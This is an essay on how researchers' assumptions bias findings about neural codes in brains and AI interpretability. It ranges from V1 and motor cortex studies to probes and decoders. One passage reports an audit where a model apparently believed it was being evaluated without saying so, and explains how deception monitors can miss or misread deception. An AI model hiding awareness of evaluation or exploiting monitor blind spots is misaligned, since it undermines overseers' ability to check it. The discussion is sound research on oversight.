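# How researchers' assumptions about neural codes bias what interpretability finds

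## What a neural code is and where the analyst's assumptions enter

A neural code is the way activity inside a nervous system stands for something, such as the colour of a fruit or a plan to move the left hand. Neuroscientists study these codes by recording from brain cells while an animal or a person sees, hears or does something. Researchers in the younger field of interpretability do much the same with artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, but they can read every internal number instead of a small sample of cells. In both fields, activity doesn't come labelled with what it stands for, so researchers must decide what to look for and where before the first experiment, and that decision shapes what they find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields, and its first principle is that every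 inference about a mechanism depends on how somebody measured it.

### Activity as points in a space

A neuron in a brain is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells, and experimenters often summarise its activity as a firing rate, in pulses per second. A neuron in an artificial network is much simpler. The program multiplies each of the neuron's inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's *activation*, a word that can also refer to a firing rate.

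Suppose that when a monkey sees a banana, one neuron fires at 5 pulses per second and another at 10. We can plot this response as the point (5, 10) on a graph with one axis for each neuron. A third neuron adds a third axis, and with several thousand neurons nobody can picture the graph, though the arithmetic stays the same. The space these axes define is called *activation space*, and each input's pattern of activity is a point in it.

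A *direction* in the space is a weighted combination of neurons. The direction (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.6 times the first neuron's activity to 0.8 times the second's, so the banana lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 along it. The first neuron's own axis is the direction (1, 0), which gives 5. A single neuron's axis is therefore one of infinitely many directions, and researchers disagree about whether it deserves special attention.

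A *variable* is anything that can differ between inputs and that an analyst might look for in the activity, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or how fast a dot moves. The system's *coding scheme* for a variable is how its activity represents that variable, including which units are involved, the format, and what else those units represent.

### Decoding and encoding

Analysts can model the relationship between activity and variables in either direction. A decoding model, usually called a *probe* in AI research, predicts a variable from the activity. The simplest kind, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, computes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "cat" if the sum passes a threshold and "dog" if it does not. An encoding model predicts the activity from the variables, such as how active a neuron will be when a cat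 appears in bright light on the left of the screen. The survey *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that these terms can confuse readers from machine learning, where "encoder" and "decoder" traditionally have other meanings.

Decoding and encoding analyses can give different impressions of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has four equally common levels of activity. Levels 1 and 2 occur only for dogs, levels 3 and 4 occur only for cats, and the brightness of the picture determines which level in each pair occurs. A decoder can always identify the animal from the neuron's activity, but an encoding model given only the animal can narrow the activity only to two of the four levels.

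Information theory can quantify this difference. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The animal *s* has an uncertainty of H(*s*) = 1 bit, the response *r* has H(*r*) = 2 bits, and the information they share is I(*s*;*r*) = 1 bit. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) defines the sensitivity of a response to a variable as I(*s*;*r*)/H(*s*), which is 1 here, and its specificity as I(*s*;*r*)/H(*r*), which is 1/2. Researchers often use decoding accuracy as a proxy for sensitivity and encoding accuracy as a proxy for specificity. Reporting only the perfect decoding here would leave out that the animal accounts for just one of the response's two bits.

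Neither model alone shows that the rest of the system uses the variable. To show that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### Five choices

Every study of a neural code involves five choices, whether or not its authors discuss them. The examples below are deliberately ordinary.

| Choice | In a brain recording | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
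| The inputs shown | Photographs of faces and houses | Sentences from English news articles |
| The variables tested | Face or house | Singular or plural subject |
| The axes examined | Each recorded neuron by itself | Directions that combine all the neurons in one layer |
| The form of readout allowed | A threshold on one firing rate | A weighted sum of activations |
| The score that counts as success | A difference in firing rate too large to put down to chance | Accuracy above 90 per cent on new sentences |

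The choice of inputs can almost determine the result by itself. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider an experiment with one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. A decoder could tell the two responses apart using activity from the retina, or from any other region where different images produce different patterns, so its success is very little evidence that the region has anything to do with cats. Success is much harder if the experimenter trains the decoder on some cats and dogs and tests it on others.

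Analysts can only probe for variables they have thought of. A probe for grammatical number, for example, cannot identify a variable that nobody considered. Some variables may not even have names. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for concepts inside a network that humans lack the words to describe. Sparse autoencoders learn their own set of directions from the activations, so analysts don't have to choose variables until they interpret those directions.

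The choice of axes matters because activity that looks disordered along one set can look orderly along another. Some parts of a network apply an operation to each neuron separately, which is a reason to treat the neurons' own axes as special there. In other parts, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out those axes, and one could rotate them without changing the computation.

Most decoders used for the readout are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum, so they can miss information in a more complicated format. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a good case for this restriction. A single downstream neuron could also compute a weighted sum, so when a linear decoder succeeds, the analyst learns something about the format of the information as well as its content. The success of a decoder that can compute anything would not reveal the format.

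The score looks like the most technical of the five and is perhaps the least discussed. Many standard analyses rank signals by variance, which is how much activity changes when the variable changes. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show that a network can depend on a variable that accounts for very little of the variance. An analyst who keeps only the largest signals will drop that variable.

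### Omission, substitution, artefact

*Omission* is the error of missing a variable that the activity does carry. For example, two neurons in a language model might each be either on (1) or off (0), with exactly one on for a sarcastic sentence and both on or both off for a sincere one. If all four patterns are equally common, an analyst who checks the neurons one at a time finds each of them on for half of the sarcastic sentences and half of the sincere ones, and rules both out. A weighted sum can't separate the two kinds of sentence either, because no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The pair still carries the variable, since *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2*a*₁*a*₂ equals 1 for every sarcastic sentence and 0 for every sincere one.

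In a *substitution*, the analyst mistakes a correlated variable for the one the neural activity encodes. In a hypothetical example from Pohl and colleagues, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while an experimenter searches the participant's brain activity for a representation of ripeness. The red apples are all ripe and the green ones are all unripe, and the experimenter finds a neuron that responds only to colour. Its sensitivity to ripeness is 1, the highest possible value. If the experimenter then uses apples whose colour and ripeness vary independently, the sensitivity falls to 0, although the neuron has not changed.

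An *artefact* is structure that the method itself supplies. For example, a designer might build a decoder to reconstruct what a person is looking at, but restrict its output to a thousand portrait photographs. When a volunteer looks at a blank grey screen, the decoder still returns a sharp face, and all of the face's detail comes from the photographs. Real reconstructions are less extreme, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that when a decoder may output only natural-looking images, the quality of the picture reflects both the brain's information and the decoder's restrictions.

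A positive result does not show which of these errors, if any, has occurred. Suppose a probe reads a language model's activations and predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether the model will refuse a request. The probe could reach that accuracy because the activations carry a variable for refusal, or because they track violent words, which happened to accompany refusal in the test requests. The activations might also carry little more than the words of the request, and a flexible probe might have learned to predict refusal from those words. In all three cases, the same activations could also contain another code for refusal in a format that the probe cannot read.

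Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They say such a correlation shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. They call explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish an *equivalence class*. More evidence of the same kind will not separate them, just as repeated weighing will not show which of two otherwise identical iron filings is magnetised. That requires a different test, such as using a magnet.

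An encoding model can predict a neuron's activity perfectly without showing which features that activity reflects. Let *f*₁ be the brightness of an image and *f*₂ its contrast, and suppose that 3*f*₁ + *f*₂ predicts the activity perfectly. A model that instead uses their sum and difference as features makes identical predictions, because 2(*f*₁ + *f*₂) + (*f*₁ − *f*₂) = 3*f*₁ + *f*₂. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for the habit of crediting whichever pair the analyst started with.

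### What "prior" means

In statistics, a prior is the probability an analyst gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. The phrase *analyst's prior* is used more broadly here to mean any assumption about the coding scheme that the method contains before the data arrive. It need not be a formal probability, though it often acts like an extreme one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. An analyst who examines neurons only one at a time has in effect given a prior of zero to every code that exists only in combinations of neurons, and more recordings of the same kind will not raise it.

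Two careful laboratories that use the same method share its prior, so they will replicate each other's omissions. This problem differs from carelessness, such as discarding inconvenient recordings, where the researcher is at fault and a stricter colleague can catch the error.

Researchers cannot avoid this bias by assuming nothing. In the essay *Science* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper recalls telling a group of physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He argued that observation always needs a chosen object and a point of view, which can mislead the observer. Most people who dissected hearts before the physician William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood saw what they expected to see. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues later remarked that physiologists find what they look for. Popper's remedy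 was to keep the conjectures and try hard to refute them.

By the same standard, a prior about neural codes is better if data can contradict it. No brain activity could have made the portrait decoder return a grey screen, so the data could not contradict its assumption. The assumption behind a linear readout can be tested if the analyst follows a failed linear readout with a nonlinear one on new data. If the nonlinear readout succeeds, the data have contradicted the assumption of linearity. An analyst who stops at the first failure will keep that assumption and mistake the failure for the absence of the variable. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, direction or whole population, as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies and testing it against the levels next to it.

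Prior assumptions also affect how researchers interpret results. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that ordinary words could describe what most of the monkey visual neurons in the study responded to. According to the paper, whether this is surprising depends on what one already assumes about the unit of neural coding.

### The question, and why AI makes it urgent

When researchers report that a brain or an AI model encodes a variable in a certain way, how much of the reported code comes from the system and how much from the method? Could the data have distinguished the two?

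This is mainly a scientific question in neuroscience, but it has become a practical one for people who want to check AI systems by examining their internals. The usual way to supervise a language model is to read what it writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at Anthropic that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and cites this as a reason to inspect activations directly. Anthropic's researchers already do so before releasing a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which their method found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

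Each of the three errors can mislead such an audit. A monitor for deception that actually tracks a correlate of deception will fail when one occurs without the other. An artefact can lead investigators to look for a motive that the model never had. Auditors ought to worry most about omission, although critics who repeat others' objections worry about it least. An auditor who finds no sign of deception has only learned that there is none in the formats the method can read.

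The assumptions behind these tools are still in dispute. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses, including the idea that models represent concepts as directions, still lack rigorous proof. Much recent work has assumed that single neurons mix too many concepts to study, and has trained a second network to separate them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence for this assumption, partly because its early tools were weak. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use individual neurons to detect harmful text and find hidden behaviours. If they are right, researchers have spent considerable effort separating concepts in networks that they could have studied neuron by neuron.

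## Single-neuron selectivity in visual and motor cortex

Until the 1990s most physiologists recorded from one neuron at a time, and many assumed that the single neuron was also the right unit to interpret. On this view, each neuron's firing rate stands for one identifiable variable, such as the angle of an edge or the force of a push, and an experimenter can discover which variable by studying that neuron alone. A full description of the brain's code would then be a long list of neurons and their meanings. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a 2019 review of research on movement, calls models "representational" if they assume that single neurons explicitly express particular kinds of information.

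A neuron is *selective* for a variable if it tends to respond differently to different values of that variable. It can be selective for dozens of variables at once, if only because the variables are correlated. Researchers who assume that the neuron stands for one of them therefore need a reason beyond selectivity for choosing that one over the others.

### The case for the single neuron

Experiments in visual neuroscience supported the assumption. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them black and white spots, which evoked strong responses from cells in the retina. The cortical cells hardly responded. Then one cell fired rapidly as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge rather than the spot, and only when the edge was at a certain angle.

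Hubel and Wiesel found that most of the cells they could get to respond in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, preferred lines or edges at a particular angle. Cells directly below one another preferred the same angle, and as the electrode moved sideways, the preferred angle changed in small, regular steps. They had been looking for cells that respond to spots, so the data contradicted their assumption, and picking out responsive cells by hand could not easily have produced such an orderly map. Later experiments that imaged whole patches of cortex at once showed the same map.

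In 1972 Horace Barlow generalized results like these into a theory he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He proposed that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection from a very large number of neurons. In his account, each of these neurons represents something about as complex as what a word describes, and faster firing signals greater certainty that the thing is present.

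Some of the best support for Barlow came later, from research on motion perception. In 1989 William Newsome and colleagues compared how well a monkey and single neurons in a motion area of its cortex could distinguish the direction in which a cloud of dots was drifting. A typical neuron did about as well as the monkey. Newsome's group then passed a weak current through an electrode in this area, and the monkeys more often reported the direction that the nearby cells preferred. This showed that activity in the area influences the monkeys' judgements, which decoding alone could not show. However, the current excites a cluster of cells, so the experiment does not show that any single cell has this influence.

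Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One unit in the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, responded to various photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the other pictures. Another responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and in costume as Catwoman, and also to her written name. Her face and her written name share no visual features, so the unit was much more likely responding to Halle Berry's identity than to anything about her appearance.

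Still, "the Jennifer Aniston cell" is probably the wrong name. Quiroga's team recorded 993 units, some of them clusters of neurons that the electrode could not separate, and 132 responded to at least one picture. If a person knows 10,000 people and things, each unit responds to exactly one of them, and a session tests about 90, we should expect about 993 × 90/10,000 ≈ 9 responsive units. The team chose some pictures that the patients knew well, which would raise the number, but 132 is far more than 9. More likely, each unit responds to many things, and the pictures happened to include one or two of them. Quiroga and his colleagues have also argued against the idea of one cell per concept.

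### How an experimenter finds a cell and names it

Quiroga's team first screened for units that responded to something, and most classic single-neuron studies began in a similar way. The experimenter lowers a thin metal electrode into the cortex while a loudspeaker turns each electrical pulse into a click, and stops when the clicks from one cell stand out from the background. They then show a range of stimuli until the clicks speed up. If no stimulus works, they move the electrode on. If one does, they adjust it, perhaps by turning a bar of light or changing its width, until the cell fires as fast as they can make it. They repeat the best stimulus and some variations, average the responses, and plot the average against whatever they varied. They name the cell after the peak of that curve, so they might call it a vertical-edge cell.

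Most of the neurons missing from a recording are lost before the experimenter has measured anything. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, 2004 slides on an argument he made with David Field, Olshausen roughly estimated these losses for a hypothetical 1,000 neurons along the electrode's path. Between 50 and 100 produce pulses too small to pick out, another 50 to 100 don't respond to the stimuli, and 500 to 600 fire so rarely that the experimenter passes them by. The lower figures add up to 600 lost cells, leaving 40 per cent of the population, an estimate that Olshausen calls generous. With the higher figures and no overlap between the groups, only 200 cells would remain.

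The loss of quiet cells makes up most of the total, and a simple model shows why it could be so large. If average firing rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *μ*, the fraction of neurons above a threshold *θ* is e^(−*θ*/*μ*). If the true mean is 1 pulse per second and experimenters overlook any cell that fires less often than that, they keep e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of the neurons. The average rate among those is *μ* + *θ* = 2 pulses per second, twice the true figure. The experimenters therefore lose most of the population and overestimate how active it is, and they can't detect either error from their recordings.

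The later steps discard no cells, but they limit what an experimenter can learn from those that remain. Averaging over repeats removes the effects of anything that changes between trials, such as the animal's alertness or the activity of neighbouring neurons. These effects may be large. Olshausen cites work by Amos Arieli and colleagues in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80 per cent of the variance in a single V1 neuron's responses.

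### How much of V1 the textbook account explained

Olshausen and Field published a fuller version of their argument in 2005 as *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* They criticized the standard model of a V1 cell. In that model, the cell adds up the light in a small patch of the image using positive and negative weights, adjusts the total according to the activity of its neighbours, and converts the result into a firing rate through a fixed curve.

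Physiologists had mostly tested this model with bars, spots and gratings (striped patterns), which are easy to control. They could not test every possible image, because even an 8 by 8 pixel image in 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. But the choice of stimulus also affects which cells get studied. An experimenter who searches with bars keeps the cells that respond to bars, finds the best bar for each one, and ends up with a collection of bar detectors.

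Hubel and Wiesel divided their orientation-selective cells into simple cells, for which the exact position of an edge matters, and complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region. Olshausen asks whether these categories are real or come from stimulating cells with bars. A standard measure of how strongly a cell's response rises and falls as stripes drift past divides V1 cells into two groups. But in 2002, Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach showed that this measure can produce two groups from a population that varies smoothly, so the division in V1 may be an artefact of the measure.

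A cell's response also depends on what surrounds the stimulus. James Knierim and David Van Essen recorded from 122 monkey V1 cells and surrounded a line with a texture of other lines, all outside the region where a stimulus normally drives the cell. On average, the texture reduced the response by 34 per cent. A tuning curve measured with an isolated line therefore describes how the cell behaves in a situation that rarely occurs outside a laboratory.

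A harder test of the standard model is to fit it to a cell and then predict the cell's response to a natural film. Olshausen and Charles Gray's laboratory did this in anaesthetised cats, using footage of animals and Everest and clips from *The Big Lebowski*. Their version of the model left out the adjustment for neighbouring cells. The correlations between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.03 to 0.79. Most were well below 0.5, so the model usually explained less than a quarter of the variance.

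Olshausen put the variance explained at 30 to 40 per cent, allowing for better results elsewhere. He multiplied this by the 40 per cent of cells that physiologists had adequately sampled to get 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves the roughly 85 per cent in his title.

The multiplication is crude because it gives every unsampled cell a score of zero, although some may behave exactly like the sampled ones. Part of the unexplained variance may also be noise that no model could predict. Models have also improved. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) used deep networks to account for about half of the predictable variance in monkey V1 responses to natural images. But a deep network that predicts a cell's responses doesn't give us a short name for the cell, so better prediction alone doesn't vindicate the older labels. I would put little weight on the 85 per cent figure and a good deal on the reasoning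 about sampling, which does not depend on it.

### The Allen Institute survey

One remedy is to show every cell the same stimuli and count all the cells, including unremarkable ones. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* describes a project of this kind in mice and notes that much of the foundational work on vision had used stimuli tuned by hand for individual neurons. In 2020, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute published an analysis of the project's data, covering nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of awake mice. The team used calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects light from a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. A cell did not have to respond to a search stimulus to be included in the sample.

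The mice saw drifting gratings, stationary gratings, scattered black and white squares, photographs and film clips. For each kind of stimulus, the researchers took the version that produced a cell's largest average response. They measured reliability as the percentage of that version's repeats on which the cell's response stood out from its spontaneous activity. They then sorted cells into classes by their reliability for both kinds of grating, photographs and films taken together.

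About a tenth of the cells responded reliably to all four types of stimulus. The textbook account predicts that cells will do this, since a cell that detects vertical edges should detect them in a grating, a photograph or a film. The largest class, about a third of the cells, responded reliably to none. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, the remaining cells had more specialised responses than the classic models predict. De Vries says in the article that the earlier studies were not a mistake, but that the cells they described are a very small fraction of the cortex.

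The third of cells in the mouse's visual cortex that responded reliably to none of the survey's stimuli may still do something visual. A cell that responds only to an approaching hawk would fall in this group, and so might one that responds to gratings only while the mouse is running. The survey avoided the bias of tuning stimuli by hand but introduced another, because a fixed set of stimuli suits most individual cells poorly. Reliability is also an indirect test of the textbook account, because a cell could respond reliably to all four kinds of stimulus without computing anything like the standard model. The proportions may not apply to cats and monkeys, whose V1 contains an orderly map of angles that mouse V1 lacks.

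The recording method also affects the measured share of responsive cells. Joshua Siegle and colleagues at the same institute compared the calcium imaging results with electrode recordings that used the same stimuli, and found a larger share of responsive cells in the electrode recordings. Electrodes tend to miss quiet cells and imaging tends to miss isolated spikes, so neither method gives the true proportion.

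### Force, direction and many other variables

Vision researchers at least control what appears on the screen. In movement research, the animal's own arm produces the variables, and the laws of physics link them. For example, a fast reach needs more force and has a higher acceleration than a slow one.

Edward Evarts began recording from single cells in the motor cortex of awake monkeys in the 1960s. In his best-known experiment, monkeys moved a wrist back and forth against loads that pulled in different directions, which let him separate force from movement. Many cells followed the force. In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues instead had monkeys move a handle from the centre of a surface to one of eight targets, and found that most cells had a preferred direction. As Georgopoulos (1994), in *New Concepts in Generation of Movement*, describes, the firing rate usually follows a cosine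 curve:

*r* = *b* + *k* cos(*φ* − *φ*₀)

Here *φ* is the direction of movement, *φ*₀ is the cell's preferred direction, *b* is its average firing rate and *k* is how strongly direction affects its firing.

One such cell cannot identify a direction, because directions equally far to either side of the preferred one produce the same firing rate. Georgopoulos treats each cell as an arrow that points in its preferred direction, with a length set by the change in its firing, and adds up the arrows. The sum, called the *population vector*, points roughly where the hand is going. When monkeys drew shapes, the population vectors laid tip to tail traced the path about 120 milliseconds ahead of the hand. Georgopoulos reads the direction from the whole population, but still assigns each cell a fixed preferred direction.

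Other laboratories looked for other variables and found them, including arm position, arm acceleration, target location, target distance, joint angles, and the order of a movement in a sequence. Moran and Schwartz (1999), in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching*, added speed and related a cell's firing to both speed and direction in a single equation. W. Thomas Thach had already reported in 1978 that he found every type of neuron he looked for, in nearly equal numbers.

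Georgopoulos explains this abundance by arguing that richer tasks reveal richer processing, since a task in which the monkey bends one joint cannot reveal anything about reaching. He acknowledges that the choice of task reflects what the experimenter already believes. In the 1960s and 1970s, many physiologists thought that the brain controlled movement joint by joint, so they designed single-joint tasks. He concludes that motor cortical cells can reflect almost every level of complexity present in a task. But if the variables in a task are correlated, researchers will also find every variable they test for, whatever the cells are doing.

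Suppose that a cell's firing rate *r* depends only on the force *F* that a monkey exerts, with *r* = 20 + 5*F* pulses per second and no noise. The monkey tends to push harder when it moves to the right, so force has a correlation of 0.8 with the rightward component of movement direction. Since *r* is a linear function of *F*, it has the same correlation with direction. Direction therefore accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in firing, which would be a respectable result for a direction cell. An experimenter who recorded only direction would have no reason to doubt that result, and would attribute the effect of force to direction.

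Measuring force as well may not help. Suppose the force sensor on the handle is an imperfect guide to the force that drives the cell, with a correlation of 0.7 between them and errors unrelated to direction. Measured force then explains only 0.49 of the variance, and direction beats it. Putting both variables in one regression does not fix the problem. The two measured variables have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the standardised weight on direction is

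(0.8 − 0.7 × 0.56)/(1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.59

while the weight on measured force is only about 0.37. The regression gives most of the credit to a variable that has no effect on the cell.

The real solution is to design a task that breaks the correlation, and physiologists have tried. Georgopoulos reviews experiments in which opposing loads made monkeys use different muscles for the same movement. About a third of the motor cortical cells followed the muscles, and direction and joint angle also affected firing. In an experiment from his own group, monkeys pushed on a fixed handle while a constant force acted in one of eight directions, and they had to make the sum of their force and the constant force point at a target. The cells' directional tuning for this net force did not change with the direction of the constant force, so the cells were not simply following the total force the animal exerted.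 This is much better evidence than a high R² in a task where the variables all change together.

### Fetz and his commentators

Eberhard Fetz, a physiologist at the University of Washington, argued in 1992 that the search for movement parameters in single neurons might be a distraction. In his view, physiologists were selecting cells with a recognisable relation to the task and ignoring those with complicated responses or none. His best evidence came from cells whose effects on muscles he could measure. He averaged a muscle's electrical activity around thousands of pulses from one cell, and a small rise just after the pulse indicated that the cell helped drive the muscle. These cells should be the most likely to have a simple relation to muscle force, but their firing patterns varied widely. Units in artificial networks he trained to produce similar outputs varied in much the same way.

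The journal published the article with commentaries, and several commentators thought Fetz too pessimistic about recording from single cells. In his reply, *Saving the baby*, Fetz wrote that he considered such recordings essential and planned to continue making them, but distrusted the habit of inferring a parameter from each one. Garrett Alexander, one of the commentators, had suggested that a label is more credible if it holds in many conditions, for instance if a cell's activity tracks direction regardless of the force required. Fetz agreed, but said that few motor cortical cells seemed to pass such tests, and that the number fell as experimenters added tasks.

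Albert Fuchs and colleagues, who studied eye movements, put less weight on cells with untidy responses, since cells with tidier ones outnumbered them. Fetz suggested that the untidy parts of different cells' responses might cancel. Suppose one cell's firing rises above its resting rate by *F* + *P* and another's by *F* − *P*, where *F* is the force needed and *P* is some unrelated signal. A muscle that adds their signals receives 2*F*. Both cells have what physiologists now call mixed selectivity, and an experimenter who discarded either as untidy would lose part of the mechanism.

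John Kalaska and Donald Crammond raised a sharper objection, that someone who searches an artificial network for units resembling real neurons can be as selective as someone who searches the brain for parameters. Fetz accepted the danger but pointed out that researchers can find out what a unit in a network does by tracing its connections, whereas in an animal they have to guess. He also partly conceded Jun Tanji's objection that different motor areas do specialise. Fetz had written that a sufficiently varied set of cells would contain examples to support any hypothesis, even if the data were completely random. In his reply, he clarified that he did not think the real data were random.

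According to the reply, some of the cortical cells that drive muscles follow steady force more closely than the motor units that produce it (each a spinal neuron and the muscle fibres it controls). Each motor unit starts firing only above a certain force and then levels off, so its firing rate is far from a linear function of total force. A physiologist who ranked cells by their correlation with force would therefore place some cortical cells above the motor units, even though the motor units produce the force directly.

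Fetz also found a possible artefact in evidence that favoured simple coding. Roger Lemon had reported that during natural hand movements, cells tended to be active together with the muscles they drove. Fetz's averaging method can detect an effect only in muscles that are active when the cell is, so the method alone would produce some of that agreement.

### Muscle control as an alternative explanation

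In 2000 Emanuel Todorov, then at University College London, worked out what recordings would look like if motor cortex did nothing except activate muscles. Many physiologists thought the correlations between cortical activity and hand movement had ruled out this possibility. Todorov argued that they had overlooked how a muscle's force depends on its length and how fast it is shortening, as well as on its activation. The faster a muscle shortens, the less force it produces for the same activation, so the cortex has to send it a stronger signal during a fast movement.

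For movement along a line, Todorov's model gives the difference in activity between cells that drive the muscles pulling the hand forward and cells that drive the opposing muscles. Leaving out a scaling factor on the external force, it is

*f* + *ma* + *bv* + *kx*

where *f* is the force on an external object, *a*, *v* and *x* are the hand's acceleration, velocity and position, and *m*, *b* and *k* are the arm's inertia, damping and stiffness. Todorov set *m* to 1 kilogram and *b* to 10 newtons per metre per second, based on measurements of human arms. In one of his simulated reaches, velocity peaked at 0.42 metres per second and acceleration at 1.85 metres per second squared. The velocity term therefore reached 4.2 newtons and the acceleration term only 1.85. A physiologist who recorded these cells during the reach would probably conclude that they encode velocity. If the monkey pushed on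 a fixed handle instead, only *f* would change, and the same cells would appear to encode force.

Todorov then applied a published analysis of real cells to his simulated ones. For each real cell, James Ashe and Georgopoulos had fitted separate models for target direction, hand position, velocity and acceleration, and labelled the cell with the variable whose model had the highest R². Direction fitted best for 47 per cent of their cells and acceleration for 6 per cent, which they took as evidence against force control. In Todorov's simulation, direction fitted best for 43 per cent of cells, although his model contained no direction term.

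More than half of those false direction cells came from the way the analysis smoothed the pulses and took square roots. When Todorov used the true firing rates instead, the share fell to 19 per cent. The rest came from correlations among the variables, since a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration can look more like direction than like any one of the three. Todorov observed that assuming direction cells exist was enough to bias the result. The analysis assigned every cell to one of four types, so it could not show that a cell belonged to none of them.

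When monkeys drew curves, the delay between the population vector and the hand seemed longer on tight curves than on gentle ones, as if the cortex's role changed along the path. Todorov's model also produces this apparent change, even though its delay is fixed at 100 milliseconds. On a tight curve the hand accelerates strongly towards the inside of the bend, and the model's acceleration term turns the population vector ahead of the hand's current direction. The delay appears to vary only if one assumes that the vector represents velocity alone.

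Todorov established that the reported correlations cannot settle whether motor cortex only controls muscles, since a system with no explicit code for direction would produce most of them. His model does not prove that it only controls muscles, either. The model cannot predict what an individual cell will do, because many different patterns of firing produce the same force. It also requires some kind of gate in the spinal cord to explain why motor cortical cells can be active long before a movement begins. Moran and Schwartz had recorded from arm muscles as well as cortex and found that muscles have preferred directions too, but with a significantly different distribution, which a simple one-to-one match between cells and muscles would not predict.

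In 2009, Jacob Reimer and Nicholas Hatsopoulos doubted whether it is meaningful to ask which movement parameter a cell represents, partly because one parameter can closely match another at a different time. Suppose a hand moves back and forth once per second, so that its position is *x*(*t*) = sin(2π*t*). Its velocity is then 2π cos(2π*t*), which equals 2π*x*(*t* + 0.25). A cell that follows the hand's current velocity is therefore indistinguishable from one that predicts its position a quarter of a second later. The same problem arises to a lesser degree in natural movements, which are less regular.

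Reimer and Hatsopoulos proposed that each cell prefers a region in a space of many movement variables. In their proposal, this region shifts with the time lag, so the cell's preferences over time describe a short piece of movement. They did not extend their scepticism to early vision, where they saw theoretical reasons for cells to have particular parameters. Olshausen and Field would presumably have been more sceptical about early vision.

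### Prostheses and what the cells encode

Directional tuning has been useful for controlling prosthetic arms. In 2013 Jennifer Collinger and colleagues reported that a woman with tetraplegia could control a robotic arm in seven dimensions, including the position and orientation of its hand, through two small grids of electrodes in her motor cortex. The decoder used the relation between each unit's firing rate and the intended velocity of the arm. Defenders of directional tuning have called prostheses an acid test for theories of how motor cortex encodes movement, and it is reasonable to ask how a decoder based on a false theory could control an arm so well.

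A decoder needs only a reliable correlation between neural activity and movement. The speed at which a muscle shortens is roughly the component of the hand's velocity along the muscle's line of pull, or *v* cos(*φ* − *φ*₀). Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out in 1988 that cells encoding muscle shortening would therefore have cosine tuning for direction. If their preferred directions were evenly spread, their population vector would point along the movement. A prosthesis built on these cells would work, and its designer might well attribute its success to a code for direction.

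Users can also see the arm, correct its errors and learn to change their neural activity to suit the decoder. In 2008 Chet Moritz, Steve Perlmutter and Fetz temporarily paralysed monkeys' wrists and connected single motor cortex cells to a device that stimulated the wrist muscles. The monkeys learned to control their wrists through these cells equally well whether or not a cell's activity had previously been related to wrist movement. Because a device can work with cells that initially had no relevant tuning, its success is weak evidence of what those cells normally encode.

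Prostheses show only that direction can be decoded from motor cortex, though this limitation hardly matters to a patient who wants to pick up a cup. Many researchers have meanwhile moved away from labeling individual cells by what they encode. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, describe a growing tendency to treat motor cortex as a system that generates commands through its own changing activity. Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024), in *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, still found direction and speed in the motor cortex of three monkeys, but in the joint activity of many neurons.

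## Mixed selectivity

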